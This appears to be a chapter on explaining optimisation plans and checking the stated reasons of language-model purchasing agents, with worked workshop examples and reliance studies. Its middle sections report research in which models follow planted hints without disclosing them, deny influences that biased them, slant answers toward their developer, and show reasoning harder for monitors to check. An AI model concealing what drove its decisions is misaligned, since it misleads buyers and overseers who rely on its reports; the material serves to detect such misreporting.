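A shadow price holds only within a range. If the workshop has *M* machine hours and the plan uses up both resources, then 2A + B = *M* and A + B = 80. Solving these gives A = *M* − 80 and B = 160 − *M*. Neither quantity can be negative, so the price of 10 euros holds when *M* is between 80 and 160. Above 160, the workshop makes only A and has no labour left, so more machine time is worth nothing. Below 80, it makes only B, and each lost machine hour costs 30 euros.

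If a breakdown left the workshop with 50 machine hours, it could make only 50 units of B and would earn 1,500 euros. A manager using the price of 10 euros per machine hour would expect profit to fall by 500 euros, to 2,100. The price of a labour hour holds between 50 and 100 hours. Each range assumes that the other resource stays the same, so a breakdown in a week when half the staff are ill needs a fresh calculation.

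### "Why not 30 of A?"

A planner who expects a customer to ask for more of A will want to know why the plan makes only 20. To answer, the software adds the requirement that A be at least 30 and solves the problem again. Making 30 of A takes 60 machine hours and leaves 40 hours for B, so profit is 1,200 + 1,200 = 2,400 euros, which is 200 less than in the original plan. The ten extra units of A earn 400 euros, but the workshop gives up 20 units of B, worth 600. The planner can now decide whether meeting the customer's request is worth 200 euros.

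A **contrastive explanation** gives the reason for one plan rather than another. According to Fox, Long and Magazzeni, planning software that offers one should normally point to a flaw in a plan that follows the user's suggestion, though it may be enough to show that the original plan is no worse.

People do seem to ask this kind of question. In the user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), which covered three planning domains, 89.9 percent of 168 questions were about a particular part of a plan and contrasted it with an alternative. The software turned such questions into constraints on the planning model, much like "at least 30 of A" above. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* suggests that this approach may not suit someone who only wants to know what an action requires or how the steps depend on each other. For example, the trainee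 who asks about motors has no rival plan in mind and needs to hear that delivery takes ten weeks.

Re-solving shows how much worse the alternative is but may not show which limit is responsible. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds the user's request to the problem and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the old one. If no plan satisfies everything, the software looks for a minimal conflict, which is a set of requirements that can't all be met together but could be if any one of them were dropped.

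For 30 of A, the conflict consists of the request, the profit requirement of 2,600 euros and the limit of 100 machine hours. Labour isn't part of it, so the planner knows that hiring more people would not help. A request for 60 of A would need 120 machine hours, more than the workshop has. The profit requirement isn't part of that conflict, so the planner learns that the request is impossible even if they accept a lower profit.

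On a set of project-scheduling problems, finding the conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for finding the plan. But an expert first has to write templates for the questions and for the wording of each type of constraint. A large problem can also contain many minimal conflicts, and the solver returns only one, so the planner may resolve that conflict and then run into another.

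*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same method, changing the model and planning again, to systems such as robots that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement. It also covers the case where the software returns no plan, which can mean either that no plan exists or that the software failed to find one. A planner who gets this result should find out which is true before telling a customer that delivery is impossible.

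The planner can also ask the counterfactual question of what would have to change for 30 units of A to be the best plan. Ten more machine hours would be enough, giving 50 units of B and a profit of 2,700 euros. Ten fewer labour hours would also be enough, but the profit would be only 2,400 euros. Raising the profit on A would not lead to 30 units, because the best plan stays at 20 units of A until A earns more than 60 euros a unit, and then jumps to 50.

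### Whole numbers, near-ties and uncertain demand

Many business decisions come in whole units, such as trucks, shifts or production batches. If the workshop has to make A and B in batches of ten, the best plan is still 20 of A and 60 of B, but one more machine hour is now worth nothing. The workshop needs ten more hours to swap a batch of B for a batch of A and earn another 100 euros. Losing just one hour, however, costs it 100 euros, because the best plan is then 10 of A and 70 of B.

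A whole-number plan has no shadow prices in the ordinary sense. When Fellahi tried to get one from six software packages, five returned an error or no value, but HiGHS, an open-source solver, returned zero, which a manager could easily read as "extra capacity is worthless". Some software ignores the whole-number requirement and reports the prices for the simplified problem. In Fellahi's example, which assigns five tasks to three production lines, the simplified problem's shadow price for an extra unit of capacity on the first line was 0.5, but re-solving the real problem with that unit added showed a saving of 2. It is safer to re-solve the real problem with the change the company is considering.

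Plans can also tie, or nearly tie. If each B earned 39 euros instead of 30, the workshop would earn 3,140 euros with 20 of A and 60 of B, and 3,120 with 80 of B. The software would choose the first plan, but if the estimate for B were 2 euros too low, the second would earn more. The planner should see the 20-euro gap so that she knows she can choose on other grounds, such as which plan the shop floor finds easier.

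A language model may give a false reason for choosing one plan over another when the two are equally good. Lera-Leri and colleagues tested a system that plans university courses. One plan put a programming course in semester 2, though semester 3 would have worked just as well. When they gave a language model the plan and the data and asked why the course wasn't in semester 3, the model's answer was that this would break the order of later courses. Their own method found no conflict and so reported that the two plans were equally good.

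Shadow prices can be ambiguous as well. If the workshop had exactly 80 machine hours, an extra hour would earn 10 euros and a lost hour would cost 30, and a solver could report either figure. Fellahi ran three solvers on a standard test problem, and they found the same best result but gave different shadow prices for the same constraints. A manager should ask whether the reported price is for gaining an hour or losing one.

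Uncertain demand can reverse the answer. Suppose demand for B is equally likely to be 40 or 80 units, and the forecast is the average, 60. The workshop can sell all the A it makes, and unsold units of B earn nothing.

| Plan | Profit if demand for B is 40 | Profit if demand for B is 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of A and 60 of B | €2,000 | €2,600 | €2,300 |
| 30 of A and 40 of B | €2,400 | €2,400 | €2,400 |

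The planner who asked for 30 of A was right, because demand is uncertain and her plan earns 100 euros more on average. The software correctly calculated that her plan would earn 200 euros less if demand were certain. When an optimiser works from a single forecast, an explanation should also include the profit at a low and a high forecast.

### A perfect explanation of a wrong plan

Suppose a machine has come back from repair and the workshop now has 140 machine hours, but nobody has updated the planning system. The system still recommends 20 of A and 60 of B. The best plan is now 60 of A and 20 of B, which earns 3,000 euros, so the company earns 400 euros less by following the recommendation.

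Every explanation in this section would still pass a check, because both shadow prices and the answer to "why not 30 of A?" are correct for the problem as entered. The explanations are faithful, since they name what produced the plan. But they only relate the plan to the model, and checking whether the model matches the factory requires a person or a measurement.

An explanation can still help someone find the mistake if it gives the limits in plain terms. A foreman can contradict "The plan makes 20 of A because the workshop has 100 machine hours", but "The plan maximises profit subject to capacity" gives him nothing to check. Showing who entered the 100 and when would also help.

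A missing constraint is harder to catch. If the company has promised a customer 30 of A and nobody entered the promise, no explanation of the plan will mention it, because the software can only report constraints that have been entered. The planner might notice the problem when she sees 20 of A in the plan, but only if she knows about the promise.

Sarwar also uses an approach called model reconciliation, which assumes that a plan puzzles people because their model of the problem differs from the system's. The system then explains the plan by correcting their model. In the workshop, the foreman has the better model, so a company needs a way for him to correct the planning system.

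### Asking in ordinary language

Few planners can add a constraint to an optimisation model themselves, so a Microsoft tool does it for them by translating their questions into code for the optimiser. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tool as OptiGuide. In one of the paper's examples, the manager of a coffee company asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. Given the question and some worked examples, the language model writes a line of code that sets those shipments to zero. A separate step checks the code for faults before the solver runs it.

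Before OptiGuide, answering a single what-if question took more than three operators and an engineer on call. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report Microsoft's own estimate that the deployed system has saved planners about 23 percent of the time they spent investigating how the company was filling demand.

Later systems handle more kinds of questions. *OptiChat* (2025) describes a system that explains models to people without optimisation training and answers their questions. It tests the system on 24 models, including versions with no feasible plan, and measures correctness separately for each type of question. In *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a system called EOR for questions about deleting or combining constraints, such as what happens when a warehouse closes. They tested both EOR and OptiGuide on the same 30 problems, with ten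 questions each.

| System | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| OptiGuide with GPT-4 | Question types like those in its examples | 93% |
| OptiGuide with GPT-4 | New question types | 84% at best |
| OptiGuide with four GPT-4 versions | EOR's test, no example | 30–47% |
| OptiGuide with four GPT-4 versions | EOR's test, one example | 55–75% |
| EOR with four GPT-4 versions | EOR's test, no example | 76–88% |
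| EOR with four GPT-4 versions | EOR's test, one example | 88–95% |

The percentages come from different tests. Li and colleagues grouped similar questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and counted a set as correct only if every answer in it was right, so their 93 percent reflects a stricter standard than scoring each question separately. Zhang and colleagues scored questions separately, on their own test. On that test, GPT-4 Turbo got 88 percent with one example and without either system, so EOR's software accounts for only part of its success. Newer language models have since replaced the ones used in these tests.

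The drop on new question types is probably the most useful finding for a buyer. Microsoft's deployed tool supports only the most common what-if questions and shows planners which types it can handle. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a planner whose decision depends on five answers will receive five correct ones only 77 percent of the time, assuming errors are independent.

Experts rated the quality of EOR's explanations above 9 out of 10, but only after Zhang and colleagues had removed every case in which the system changed the model wrongly, so the scores don't measure how convincing a wrong answer sounds. EOR also rates the importance of a change partly by counting how many items in the model it alters. By that count, going from 100 to 101 machine hours in the workshop is as big a change as going from 100 to 200, though the first adds 10 euros of profit and the second adds 600.

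Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how many of the conflicting constraints GPT-4o mentioned in its explanations. When it received the constraints as a plain list, it mentioned 64 percent of them for course planning and 69 percent for project scheduling. When it also received the links between the constraints, it mentioned 84 and 85 percent. These figures measure completeness, not accuracy. The course-planning explanations also scored about 21 on an index that estimates how many years of education a reader needs, which is more than most planners have. A solver run also doesn't establish whether a language model's own stated reasons are true.

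The most serious errors are those that look like valid answers. Li and colleagues saw the language model write code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong. In the workshop, the model could make such an error by writing "at most 30 of A" instead of "at least 30 of A". The original plan already satisfies that constraint, so the solver would return the same profit of 2,600 euros, and the planner would conclude that making 30 of A would not reduce profit. If the screen also shows the added constraint and the new plan, she will see that she asked for at least 30 of A and got 20.

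## Checking the reasons a language model gives

The manufacturer's agent usually orders 500 brackets a month. This month it orders 300, with a note to the buyer that reads "Reduced because demand fell." The forecast did fall, from 490 to 450. But the warehouse also lost some racking, which left room for only 300 brackets. The buyer needs to know which change caused the cut, because she can ignore a dip in demand but may have to rent space if storage is short.

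A solver's explanation can be faithful because software derives it from the same problem that produced the plan. A language model instead writes the quantity, and then the reason for it, by repeatedly calculating which small piece of text is likely to follow everything before it. When it writes the reason, it doesn't look up a record of the calculation behind the 300. "Demand fell" is a likely phrase next to a smaller order, so the model could write it whatever caused the cut.

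Many models now write out their reasoning, called a **chain of thought**, before they answer. The model uses this text when composing its answer, so the text can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the chain of thought is also output, and the model may already have been likely to give a particular answer before it wrote the first line. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that in almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought (244 of 1,000), researchers treated them as a way to interpret the model.

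### Planting a hint

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers plant a cause they know about. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is

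(answers the hint changed, with the hint mentioned) ÷ (all answers the hint changed).

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of them, the rate is 25 percent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early studies of the reasons models give. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or sample questions whose answers followed a pattern of position. These features shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

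Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, and hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models mentioned the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests this may be because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed, and his judge counted more answers as mentioning the hint. A second judging method raised the overall rate on the same answers from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A vendor that quotes a single faithfulness rate should therefore also disclose the hints and the judging method.

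How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned one from a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but mentioned being told that they had chosen the same answer before only 35.5 percent of the time. A purchasing agent that can see last month's order has a hint similar to the second kind, and may likewise fail to mention it when giving its reasons.

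Buyers usually read only the final answer, which reveals less about the model's reasons than the reasoning text does. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

A company that tells its agent to list every influence on an order may get a list that includes influences that didn't exist. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models on questions with planted hints. With no special instruction, the models mentioned the hints in 20.7 percent of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8 percent). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100 percent, but in a smaller test on questions with no hint, the same instruction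 produced false reports 68.2 percent of the time. The 20.7 percent isn't comparable with Young's rates because Mehta matched keywords and counted every hint, including those that had no effect.

### What newer models do

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly, so a switch to the wrong answer was unlikely to be due to ignorance. All 11 followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. The rate of undisclosed hint-following ranged from 3 percent of questions for two open models to 38 percent for GPT-5.5, after subtracting how often each model picked the hinted answer when given no hint.

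Recent models often ignore planted hints, which makes the test less informative. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a condition that should not affect the answer and compares many runs. In one task, the user asks for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. When an estimate below 40 million would trigger the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million. At 48 million, it wrote in its reasoning, "that's my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed", but it then kept revising the inputs and finished at 36 million.

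The pattern of estimates implies that about 80 percent of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were biased, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6. Gemini's reasoning often included statements that it was aiming for the donation, while Claude's often included denials of any influence. The researchers developed most of their tasks on Claude models, so the figures don't support a ranking of the vendors. But a buyer can't rely on an agent's statement that it ignored something.

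Some vendors show companies only a summary of the model's reasoning. Betley and colleagues found that summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning sometimes attributed an estimate to the donation when the full reasoning did not.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

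### When the model has to write to think

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests make chains of thought look worse than they are. An explanation that omits a hint, they argue, may be incomplete rather than false, since any short account of a large computation has to be selective. They sampled the reasoning repeatedly on questions where a hint had changed the answer. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it reached nearly 90 percent for one small model but stayed below half for two others. For hints hidden in data tags or formatting, taking more samples hardly raised this chance.

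That is a fair point about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it makes little difference to the buyer whether her note is false or incomplete. If it leaves out the storage limit, she may wait for demand to recover when she should be renting space.

Another reply is that a model can hide an influence only if it can process that influence without writing anything down. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that required calculation. One hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. That makes the sum 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. For most models, the rate of following hints without disclosing them fell close to the level expected with no hint. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always showed the calculation.

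METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports an experiment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models clues to the answers of maths problems they couldn't otherwise solve. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. It counted reasoning as faithful if the reasoning mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working the clue out. When the reasoning had to mention the clue to count as faithful, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

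METR also used a second model to check the reasoning for signs that the first model had used a clue. The second model correctly flagged 99.3 percent of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the rest. If those rates held for the manufacturer's 4,000 small orders, and a hidden influence affected 40 of them, the second model would flag nearly all 40 along with about 150 unaffected orders, leaving a buyer about 190 to check instead of 4,000.

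These results support reading the chain of thought when an agent has done something complicated, such as combining six delivery dates into a schedule. They are less reassuring about the brackets, because "room for 300", a supplier's name and last month's order are all as easy to take in as a simple hint.

What counts as complicated also depends on the model. Most of the models Dhoot and colleagues tested needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without it. The study doesn't show whether a model ignored a hard hint because it couldn't work the hint out or because it was less willing to follow the hint once it had to spell out the steps.

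### Changing the inputs

A company can find out why its agent ordered 300 brackets without settling this debate. It can run the decision again with different inputs and see which ones change the order.

The supplier sells brackets in boxes of 100. The buyer's team works on a copy of the system that can't send orders. The team first keeps the forecast at 450 and restores the old storage limit of 600 brackets. It then keeps the storage limit at 300 and restores the old forecast of 490. Finally, it restores both old values.

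| Forecast | Room in the warehouse | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 450 (now) | 300 (now) | 300 |
| 450 (now) | 600 (before) | 500 |
| 490 (before) | 300 (now) | 300 |
| 490 (before) | 600 (before) | 500 |

Only the storage limit affects the order size. Demand did fall, but the agent would have ordered 300 anyway, so the reason in the note is false.

Other results need more care.

| What brings the order back to 500 | Verdict on "demand fell" |
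|---|---|
| Only more storage | False |
| Only higher demand | Supported |
| Either change alone | Incomplete, because the cut needed both causes |
| Only both changes together | Incomplete, because either cause was enough |
| Neither change, nor both together | Unsupported, so look for another input |

The fourth row of this table is the reason for restoring both inputs. If the forecast had also dropped to 300, restoring either input alone would leave the order at 300, and the team might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

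A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one run per condition isn't enough. The team might run each condition ten times and compare the medians. It should decide beforehand what counts as a move, such as the order recovering at least half the cut, which is 100 brackets here. Each run should start a new conversation, because an agent that can see its earlier note may stick to it. If the storage limit appears in both a database and an email, the team has to change both. It should also avoid labelling the runs as a test, since Betley and colleagues found that a note calling the prompt an evaluation reduced bias on average.

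The test also needs the exact inputs the agent had when it made the decision, which the company can recover only if it logged them.

### When an input sways only some of the runs

An influence may be too weak to show in a median. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks when the label named a more capable model, and mostly gave no sign that they had used the labels. An agent that compares suppliers' quotes could favour a familiar name in the same way.

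To check, the manufacturer could give the agent two equally good quotes 100 times with the names hidden and 100 times with the names shown. If the agent picks the usual supplier 50 times without names and 70 times with them, the share of biased runs is

(0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

This formula, which Betley and colleagues use, assumes that the model always picks the favoured supplier in a biased run and chooses as if the names were hidden in every other run. The 70 runs that picked this supplier are the 40 biased runs plus half of the other 60. If the model's reasoning mentions favouring the name in 15 runs, at least 25 biased runs contain no such mention. Nobody can tell which ones, so the company can't correct those choices one by one, but it can hide the names.

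### How many cases, and what to report

Testing the brackets shows whether the reason in one note is true. To find out how often the agent's reasons are false, the company needs to check a random sample of the agent's decisions, because choosing cases that already look suspicious would make the rate seem higher than it is.

The sample size depends on how low a rate of false reasons the company wants to establish. If 5 percent of the reasons were false, a random sample of 59 would have about a 5 percent chance of containing none. So if the company finds no false reasons in such a sample, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, it would need a sample of 299 with no false reasons.

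If the first cases turn up false reasons, the company needs to test enough cases to estimate the rate. With 12 false reasons in 100 cases, the true rate is probably between 7 and 20 percent, and finding 36 in 300 would narrow that range to about 9 to 16 percent. A sample of 100 is a reasonable start, because even 7 percent would be too high for buyers to act on the notes without checking. Testing 100 cases under four conditions, with ten runs per condition, takes 4,000 runs, which software can do overnight if the agent is fast.

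A useful report might read:

"We drew 100 cases at random from the 640 orders in March whose notes gave falling demand as the reason. The reason was false in 12 cases (95 percent interval 7 to 20 percent), incomplete in 9 and supported in 74. We could not classify 5."

The company should also report the model version, the number of runs per condition and the rule for what counted as a move. It should report results for each common reason separately, since an agent's reasons may be accurate about demand but not about suppliers. It should keep unclassified cases in the total, or someone could improve the result by leaving difficult cases unclassified.

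The company has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Dhoot and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. One stage reduced the share of hints the model followed from 19 to 15 percent, but raised the share of followed hints that its reasoning concealed from 43 to 57 percent. An update could make the manufacturer's agent harder to mislead but more likely to conceal the influence in its notes when it is misled.

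### Three ways to write the note

The company can also reduce the number of false reasons by changing how the system produces explanations. In the simplest design, the model explains itself, as the bracket agent did. In another, the forecasting software and the solver compute the facts, including what re-solving shows about the storage limit, and the model only puts them into sentences. A stricter version adds code that compares every figure in those sentences with a logged value and blocks the note if any figure doesn't match.

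| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model explains itself | Nothing, though the note may give the buyer a lead | Invented reasons, invented figures, omissions |
| The model narrates computed facts | The need to guess at a reason | Misquoted figures, false links between facts, omissions |
| Code also checks every figure | Misquoted and invented figures | False links between facts, omissions |

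Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that applies the idea behind the narrated designs. A language model translates a question into a program, and the program computes the answer, so the reasoning shown is what produced the answer. The method works only for questions that someone can express as a program. This is usually possible for purchase quantities but may not be for judging whether a supplier is in trouble.

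Narrating computed facts also works only if the solver set the order. If the agent is allowed to adjust the solver's quantity, the note can describe the solver's plan accurately but omit the adjustment. The company should either send the solver's quantity unchanged or log each adjustment and print it in the note.

The code has to check that each figure in the model's explanation matches the right quantity in the log, not merely that the number appears there somewhere. If the log records a forecast of 450 and warehouse room for 300, the sentence "The forecast is 300 and the warehouse has room for 450" swaps the two, but a check that only searches the log for each number would pass it. It is safer to have the model write the name of a logged value, such as "forecast", and let the code insert the number.

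Even then, the note could read "The forecast fell from 490 to 450, so the order is 300." All three figures are correct, but the fall in the forecast isn't the reason the order is 300. A program that compares numbers can't catch this error. The company could forbid the model to write causal sentences and have code produce them from the re-solved plans instead.

### True facts that mislead

With the word "so" removed, the note might read: "The forecast fell from 490 to 450. The supplier's price rose by 2 percent. The order is 300." Every statement is true and would pass the code's checks, but the buyer will still conclude that demand or price caused the cut, because the note doesn't mention storage.

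An omission like this can occur without any intent to deceive, as when GPT-4o gave incomplete lists of conflicting constraints in the tests by Lera-Leri and colleagues. But omissions and emphasis can also favour one option. In another task by Betley and colleagues, users asked for research papers to help them decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, their developer, than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Most of the models tested never mentioned a possible bias. A reader could look up every paper and still miss the slant, because detecting it requires comparing answers across many runs.

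The company can deal with the most damaging omissions by having code, rather than the model, choose which facts to show. For every changed order, the code could print the old and new forecasts, each limit the plan has reached, and the smallest change that would restore the old quantity. The model can add sentences underneath. The buyer would see "Storage limit reached: 300" before reading anything about demand.

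## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A buyer who sees "Storage limit reached: 300" at the top of a note has better information than before, but she may not make better decisions. Companies often judge explanations by how many recommendations people accept, because the software already records that number, but acceptance can rise without decisions improving.

Suppose the manufacturer's planners review 200 recommendations without explanations and then a similar 200 with them. In each batch, 160 are right and 40 are wrong.

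| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and accepted | 144 | 152 |
| Right, but overridden | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong, but accepted | 24 | 32 |
| Wrong, and overridden | 16 | 8 |
| Share accepted | 84% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 160 | 160 |

A vendor could truthfully report that explanations raised acceptance from 84 to 92 percent, even though the number of correct decisions stayed at 160. The planners accepted eight more right recommendations, but also eight more wrong ones. Accepting all 200 without reading them would also have produced 160 correct decisions.

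Appropriate reliance means accepting recommendations that are right and rejecting those that are wrong, so a company has to measure two errors:

overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
underreliance = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations

With explanations, overreliance rose from 60 to 80 percent and underreliance fell from 10 to 5 percent. Whether the manufacturer gains overall depends on the cost of each error. If these are medium orders, accepting a wrong recommendation loses 4,500 euros. The explanations then leave the manufacturer 32,000 euros worse off if overriding a correct recommendation costs 500 euros in express shipping, but 44,000 euros better off if it stops a production line and costs 10,000 euros.

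### When people can follow the model

In a field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees received recommendations from two algorithms on how many products to send to each store, and did worse with the one they could understand (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, that algorithm used a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales and made the recommendations for half of the decisions. The recommendations for the other half came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

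When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often and performed better with it. Stores ran out of stock more often and sold less when employees overruled the simple average. DeStefano and colleagues also held 31 interviews with 14 employees, which suggested that when the simple average gave a surprising recommendation, employees came up with a story about what had gone wrong in the calculation and corrected it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting.

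The experiment doesn't show that companies should hide explanations. The researchers attribute employees' greater acceptance of the machine-learning model's advice to two things together: employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the model, and they couldn't see how it worked. The employees also saw two different models, whereas a test of explanations would present the same recommendation with and without an explanation. Finally, accepting more advice helped because the advice was good. If someone had loaded the wrong sales table, employees who questioned the simple average might have saved money.

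The clothing chain Zara had the opposite problem, with managers ignoring good advice because they focused on remaining stock instead of revenue. Its software recommended clearance prices to maximise revenue, and in a 2008 pilot in two countries it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that in the winter of 2010 managers followed the recommendation in 61.0 percent of cases at Zara-owned stores, but only 46.4 percent at franchised stores. Managers were used to clearing the shelves before the sale ended. They were more likely to depart from the recommended price when the remaining stock would take more weeks to sell, often by cutting a price that the software would have kept.

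Zara first added a revenue score to the screen, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. A year later, Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points more than the share followed by managers of Zara's own stores. The score had probably meant little to franchise managers until they could compare it with an earlier one.

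Zara introduced both changes everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The results also varied among franchise managers. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among those who had followed the fewest recommendations but fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed the most. Adherence alone doesn't show whether the second group was starting to ignore good advice or to notice bad advice.

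### Which overrides are worth keeping

A company that distrusts its planners' overrides might ban them. An American car-parts retailer tested this with software that flagged slow-selling products for removal from stores. Buyers rejected more than half of the software's choices. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial by the researchers Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, covering more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while a random selection of others ignored them.

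The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. New products have no sales history for software to learn from, and buyers hear from suppliers which parts are starting to sell. The overall result was negative because most car parts are not new. Banning overrides would have raised average profit, but it would also have prevented the most valuable ones.

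In a later experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain changed the forecast that went into the stock calculation instead of vetoing the result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profit was 4.92 percent higher than with full automation. The two experiments involved different tasks, so they don't establish that people should always correct inputs rather than outputs. Still, if a planner enters "this customer will cancel 200 units", the software can use that fact in every order that depends on that customer, whereas changing one order from 500 to 300 corrects only that order.

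The gains were very uneven. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The fifth of products that had earned the most margin the year before accounted for 97 percent of the net gain, and the merchants' changes reduced profit among some of the low earners. Yet among established products, merchants adjusted 82 percent of the high earners and 79 percent of the low earners, so the override rate would not have shown where their changes helped.

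The appendix also explains how a merchant with good information can make a forecast worse. Say a merchant hears that a customer is leaving and cuts the forecast by 200 units, but the customer was only going to buy 60. A forecast that was 60 too high is now 140 too low. In general, if ε is the forecast's error and η is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the new error, a measure of how widely it scatters, is

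var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments reduce the scatter only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). In this experiment the adjustments added about 2,360 to the variance and the covariance term subtracted about 4,130, so the merchants improved the forecasts overall.

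Demand planners elsewhere seem to meet that standard less reliably. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, an earlier survey of 149 forecasters, concluded that many organisations would forecast better if they limited such adjustments.

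Sorting overrides before they take effect may work better than limiting them all. Zalando, the online fashion retailer, lets software set most prices but allows category managers to overrule it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked the managers' proposed discounts by how much Zalando's own software predicted the profit margin would differ between its price and the manager's. They then ran two experiments of about two weeks each, in which Zalando blocked some of the discounts without telling the managers.

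| What Zalando blocked | Effect on profit from the affected products |
|---|---|
| Discounts in the worst half of the ranking, on about 33,000 products | Up 237% |
| All discounts, in a trial of 650,000 products | No significant change |
| Within that second trial, the better half of the ranking | Down |
| Within that second trial, the worse half of the ranking | Up, but possibly by chance |

The 237 percent figure is probably so large because these products earned little to begin with, and half of them would have made a loss. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount, because a coat kept at full price earns a better margin when it sells but may still be in the warehouse in spring.

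The manufacturer could rank its planners' overrides in the same way, but the ranking would come from the software the planners are trying to correct. When the workshop's machine came back from repair, the software would have ranked the foreman's better plan as impossible because nobody had entered the machine's extra hours. A low rank is therefore a good reason to ask the foreman to explain his plan, but not to block it.

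People sometimes make better decisions than an algorithm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. If the agency had judged the algorithm by how many managers accepted its lists, full acceptance would have looked like a success.

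### Explanations of wrong advice

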